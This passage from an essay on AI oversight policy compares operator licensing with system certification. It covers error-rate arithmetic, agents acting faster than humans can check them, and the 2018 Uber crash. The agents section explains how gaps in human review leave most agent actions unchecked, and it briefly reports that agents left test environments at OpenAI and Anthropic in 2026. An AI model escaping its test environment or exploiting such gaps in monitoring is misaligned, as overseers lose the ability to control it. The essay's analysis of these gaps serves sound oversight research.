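Real errors may be rare, which makes it difficult to test whether people catch them. If the tool is wrong on 1% of scans, an exam with 20 errors needs 2,000 scans and, at 30 seconds each, takes nearly 17 hours. If the tool is wrong on 30% of scans, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment, 67 scans are enough and the exam takes about half an hour. But candidates would soon realise that the tool was unreliable and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Knowing that it was an exam would have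 a similar effect.

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could plant errors in AI output in the same way, but it would have to reveal each one before anybody acted on it in treating a patient, and keep the planted errors from slowing down urgent cases. Over a year, this would give a much better estimate than an exam could of how often someone catches errors, including on days when the department was short of staff.

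In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist takes little effort, and an auditor might use one to confirm that the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. But every physician in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could probably have met the first two requirements, and wrong advice still misled them.

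Langer and colleagues favour evidence from real performance but give several reasons why it is hard to get. Designing a good test requires people who understand both experiments and psychology, and small organisations rarely employ them. Results from one setting may not apply in another, since watching a self-driving car requires staying alert for hours, while reviewing loan decisions requires recognising unfair treatment. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the software or staff change.

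Some errors are hard to plant in an exam because people disagree about what counts as an error. A later scan can settle whether a patient had a bleed, but there are several definitions of fairness, and a ranking of job applicants can't satisfy all of them. An examiner would have to choose one, and the overseer's catch rate would depend partly on that choice. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so an exam based only on clear factual mistakes would leave out part of the job.

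Without agreed standards, Langer and colleagues warn, organisations could justify almost any form of oversight after the fact. They suggest combining methods, such as using a checklist first and testing performance when the results are unclear. This would save money, but a department with excellent paperwork and poor overseers could pass. It would be safer to decide who needs a performance test by how much harm a missed error could do. A hospital that uses AI to look for brain bleeds should have to test its overseers even if it passes the checklist.

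Hospitals could also share the cost. If hundreds use the same head-scan tool, one organisation could build a large set of test scans for all of them and add new errors after each update. Each hospital would then need only a smaller local test, with its own patients and usual number of staff.

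## Which failures each strategy misses

Even an overseer who catches most errors can't correct the ones she misses, and people can still use a certified system unsafely. Licensing and certification therefore miss different accidents, and some accidents get past both. The table below compares them on seven ways in which work with an AI system can go wrong. The comparison favours both strategies because it assumes that the licence tests people on the tool they will use and that an independent assessor has examined the system.

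| Failure | Operator licence alone | System certification alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| System fault under correct use | Misses it, because the tool can act before any doctor looks | Catches it if the assessor's tests include the fault | Miss faults that the tests left out and no operator sees in time |
| Operator's error with a sound system | Reduces it by excluding people who lack the skill | Reduces it slightly, because a clear screen prevents some slips | Leave slips by skilled people who are tired or interrupted |
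| System fault that the operator fails to catch | Reduces it a little, because skilled people still follow convincing advice | Reduces it by leaving fewer faults to catch | Leave rare faults, which overseers stop expecting |
| Deliberate misuse | Deters people who fear losing a licence | Blocks only requests that look suspicious | Miss a licensed user whose requests look ordinary |
| Use in a setting the system was not built for | Prevents it if the scope of practice rules out the setting | States the intended use but cannot enforce it | Prevent most of it if licence holders must follow the certificate's limits |
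| Change to the system after approval | Misses it, because the exam covered the old version | Catches declared updates but not gradual drift | Miss drift unless somebody measures results locally |
| Pressure or understaffing by the employer | Misses it, because the employer sets the workload | Misses it, because the assessor tests the tool and not the rota | Miss it, because neither applies to the employer |

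The two strategies complement each other best when the person and the system fail for unrelated reasons. A screen that shows the patient's name beside the scan may alert a clinician who has opened the wrong file, and a skilled clinician may spot an obvious bleed that the head-scan tool scored low.

Combining licensing with certification is less effective if each relies on the other. An assessor might accept a tool that is wrong on 2% of scans because licensed radiologists will check it, while the licensing board sets an easy exam because the tool is certified. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react was a mistake of this kind. Each decision can look reasonable alone, so a regulator would have to test the person and the tool together to find the problem.

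Neither licensing operators nor certifying systems addresses understaffing, because the employer causes it. Radiography regulators can act against the employer because they license the company as well as the operator, and supervision ratios in pharmacies limit how many people an employer can place under each pharmacist.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula gives the number of wrong results that reach the public, H:

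H = N[e(u + (1−u)(1−c)) + (1−e)f]

Here N is the number of cases, e is the AI's error rate, and u is the share of its errors that no overseer could see. The overseer catches a fraction c of the other errors and overrides correct output at rate f.

Suppose the tool reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 (2%) wrong. Assume for now that an overseer could in principle see all of these errors, so u is zero. Let c be 45.5%, the share of mammograms that the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment rated correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The overseer then catches 91 errors and misses 109. If she also overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct results, she adds 98 errors, and 207 wrong results reach patients. The 1% is invented, as are the other values in the table below.

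| Situation | AI errors that get through | Correct results wrongly overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 109 | 98 | 207 |
| Training raises c to 70% | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| A better tool halves e to 1% | 55 | 99 | 154 |
| The same better tool, but c falls to 25% | 75 | 99 | 174 |
| Starting point, but u is 50% | 155 | 98 | 253 |
| u is 50%, and training raises c to 70% | 130 | 98 | 228 |

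At the starting point, the hospital would have fewer wrong results without the overseer, because the tool alone makes only 200 errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce mistakes and biases, and here she introduces slightly more errors than she removes. Keeping her may still be justified. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan, the benefit of catching 91 missed bleeds far outweighs the harm of 98 unnecessary scans. But some of her wrong overrides may dismiss correct warnings of a bleed, and those are as dangerous as the tool's own misses.

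Teaching her to overrule the tool less often when it is right could help as much as teaching her to catch more of its errors. Cutting the rate of wrong overrides (f) from 1% to 0.5% would save 49 patients from a wrong result, as many as raising the catch rate (c) from 45.5% to 70%. Even if she caught every error, 98 patients would still get a wrong result because she overruled a correct one.

Halving the tool's error rate reduces the total to about 154 if the overseer stays equally alert, but she may become less alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya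 Air flight 182, which crashed in 2021. When the automatic throttle malfunctioned, the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

If the catch rate fell to 25%, the better tool would save 33 patients from a wrong result instead of 53. Less alert overseers could therefore cancel only part of the benefit in this example. Even if they caught nothing, the total would be 199, which is still below 207.

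An inspector would have trouble noticing the decline, because the hospital's training records would look the same whether the catch rate was 70% or 25%. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that an overseer's ability to step in doesn't show in the output and decays when the system performs well.

Training is also less useful when the errors are hard to see. Hospitals may buy a tool because it detects patterns too subtle for the human eye, and Htin points out that a clinician cannot verify such findings by looking. If half of the tool's errors are invisible, the same training saves about 25 patients from a wrong result instead of 49. Halving the tool's error rate would save about 76 if the catch rate stayed the same.

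A hospital therefore needs to estimate u before it decides how much to spend on training. It could give a panel of experts an exam with planted errors, like one for overseers but with no time limit. Any error the whole panel missed could reasonably be counted toward u. If there were many such errors, an exam for ordinary overseers would be the wrong remedy.

### The same fault in every hospital

The formula gives the same total whether 200 errors have 200 different causes or one, but the difference matters a lot to patients. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of small bleeds, for unrelated reasons. Both will miss the same bleed only 1% of the time, so a second opinion is very valuable. If both simply accept the score from the same tool, which misses 10%, the second opinion adds nothing. Going to another hospital for it may not help, because that hospital may use the same software.

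Lohn explains that the car industry's safety standard lets engineers meet its strictest level with two components built to a much lower level, as long as the two are properly independent. A radiologist and an AI tool come closer to that independence when the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the tool's score.

Using a second AI system to check the first may not provide much independence. Bauer's formula for how often someone can prove that an AI system failed accounts for this. Suppose an independent checker could establish 80% of failures. If the checker instead uses the same underlying model as the system and shares half of its errors, the formula gives 40%.

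A licensing board has difficulty noticing a fault that many users of an AI system share because it looks at one person at a time. If a fault in a scan-reading tool affects one patient in 2,000, a hospital that scans 1,000 people a year will see it about once every two years. Across 500 such hospitals, it will affect 250 patients a year. The boards might blame each case on a careless radiologist, but anyone who combined the reports would see that the tool was faulty.

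Once somebody finds a fault in shared software, the provider can correct it everywhere with one update, whereas correcting a bad habit among thousands of radiologists would take years. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 could at least make the same repair to every machine. So certification suits shared faults better than licensing does, but mainly if the certifier keeps collecting reports after approval.

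### Agents that act faster than anyone can check

The head-scan tool's score has no effect until a doctor acts on it. An AI agent may send a message, change a file or make a payment itself, and one company can run many agents.

Suppose an overseer needs 30 seconds to check an action, so she can check 120 an hour. A hundred agents that each take one action a minute take 6,000 an hour. She checks 2% of them, and if she catches 70% of the errors in those, she catches 1.4% of all errors. The errors in actions she never checks have the same effect as those in u, though a better expert could have spotted them. Checking every action would take 50 overseers, one for every two agents, and the company would lose much of what it hoped to save.

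It would be more practical to send the overseer only the actions that could do serious harm. If these are 1% of all actions, she has 60 to check each hour, which takes half her time. But software will probably have to decide which actions are dangerous, and she won't see the ones it wrongly classes as harmless. Licensing her wouldn't reveal these errors, so an assessor should test the sorting software as carefully as the agents themselves.

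An agent's speed causes a separate problem because it can finish five more steps while the overseer is reading about the first, and she can't always reverse them. She may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but she can't take back a message containing a patient's diagnosis. For agents, c should count only the errors that somebody stops before they do harm, which may be far fewer than the errors somebody eventually notices. Requiring the agent to wait for approval solves this but makes it much slower.

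Gaube and colleagues accept that humans may sometimes be unable to oversee AI effectively. In such cases, a harder licensing exam would only give the public false confidence. Expertise was not enough in 2026, when agents left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies' own experts were running them, and the tests came before any product approval.

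### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The car approached at about 45 miles an hour. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from its data and cameras.

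| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Has failed to recognise her as a pedestrian | Is looking down as the car leaves a curve, where an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg |
| 1.2 | Finds that a collision is imminent and delays emergency braking | Is looking down |
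| About 1 | Is still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Has not made an emergency stop | Begins to steer |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crossing, although Uber had prepared its operators for this using motorised dummies on a closed course.

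Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms. In an emergency, the software waited one second in case the danger passed or the operator acted. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

An operator licence would probably not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez, the car's operator, had an ordinary driving licence, had completed three weeks of training, and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Uber had rewarded her for good performance. The NTSB concluded that her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough.

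Uber had also removed several protections that did not depend on the operator's attention. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the car might receive conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre recreated the situation with a dummy on a test track, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

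About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Distraction like Vasquez's was therefore a known hazard of the job, and Uber could have expected it from some of the operators it had trained.

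Most of the changes Uber made after the crash did not rely on better drivers. It found a way to keep Volvo's automatic braking on, rewrote its software to account for people crossing the road anywhere, and limited its tests to 25 miles an hour. It also brought back the second employee and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber extended its driver training too, but in its own simulation the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash without the driver's help.

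### Who takes the blame

Vasquez was the only party to face criminal charges. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone. They also argued that an accident was bound to happen once Uber left her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that her one job was to watch the road.

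*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this crash to introduce a broader worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's designers and its reputation.

In Elish's account of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, although the control room's designers had left the operators without the information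 they needed.

The Uber crash fits less well, because Vasquez could have seen Herzberg and braked. It was fair to blame her, though not her alone. The NTSB, whose reports do not decide legal responsibility, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's failure to check test programmes properly. Other companies and states could learn what to change from those findings, but not from one driver's conviction.

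A licence could make it easier to blame the operator and look no further. A licensing board can suspend one person quickly, and the company can say that it used only qualified staff. Taking action against the company takes longer because it requires finding out who disabled the brakes, who removed the second employee and what they knew. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. Any fair disciplinary process would need to take into account what the worker could have known at the time.

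A good argument for naming an overseer is that, without one, everyone can assume a colleague is watching the system. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must assign oversight to specific people and train them. A named overseer also knows that somebody will ask what she did. A licence could give her grounds to refuse an unsafe shift if the law protected her job.

This reply justifies naming people, but not only the person nearest the accident. Responsibility should go to people who can change what they answer for, and a licensed driver can change very little. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, also did that job, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging their risks. It would have been more useful to name one person who had to approve disabling the brakes and another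 who had to approve sending operators out alone.

### Why design usually ranks above training

Safety engineers have a general rule for choosing between measures like these. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American government's research institute for workplace safety, ranks them in order of how well they generally work:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Replace it with something safer.
3. Use engineering controls, such as barriers or changes to the equipment.
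4. Use administrative controls, which include training, rest breaks and limits on access.
5. Give workers protective equipment.

Measures rank higher when they work without much human effort. A guard that the manufacturer has fixed over the blade protects a worker even when she forgets her training.

A hospital could apply most of this ranking to its head-scan tool. It could eliminate one danger by preventing the tool from moving any patient to the back of the queue. An engineering control might hide the score until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. Training her to distrust low scores and requiring her to hold a licence would both be administrative controls.

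Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out a similar order. The provider of a high-risk system must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add suitable measures to control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect deployers to have. A provider that sells to small clinics should therefore not design a tool that only a specialist can use safely.

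The provider's duty to reduce risks covers only those it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it doesn't cover a hospital's decision to give one radiologist too many scans. The most feasible design may also leave a lot of risk for the people who use it.

The formula for errors only partly supports the ranking. When the overseer could see every error, training saved 49 patients from a wrong result and the better tool saved 53, or only 33 if she became less alert. A hospital might reasonably choose training if it were much cheaper. The better tool clearly wins when the overseer can't see half of the errors. It also helps every hospital that buys it, whereas each hospital has to pay for its own training and repeat it as staff leave or forget.

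Engineering controls can fail too, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. NIOSH recommends comparing the risks of a safer substitute with those of the original, and the same caution makes sense for a new safeguard. NIOSH also says the best engineering controls stop users from interfering with them. Volvo's emergency brakes were built into the original car and needed no action from the driver, but Volvo had let Uber build a test car in which they switched off.

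Training remains necessary where no design can remove the danger, and while engineers are still working on a better one. Someone also has to know what to do when a safeguard breaks. The ranking of controls is therefore a reason to improve the system before relying on the operator, but it does not necessarily favor certification over licensing. Certification makes a system safer only if the assessor makes the provider change the design. An assessor who had approved Uber's test car because it had a trained driver would still have been relying on an administrative control, even though the certificate was for the car.
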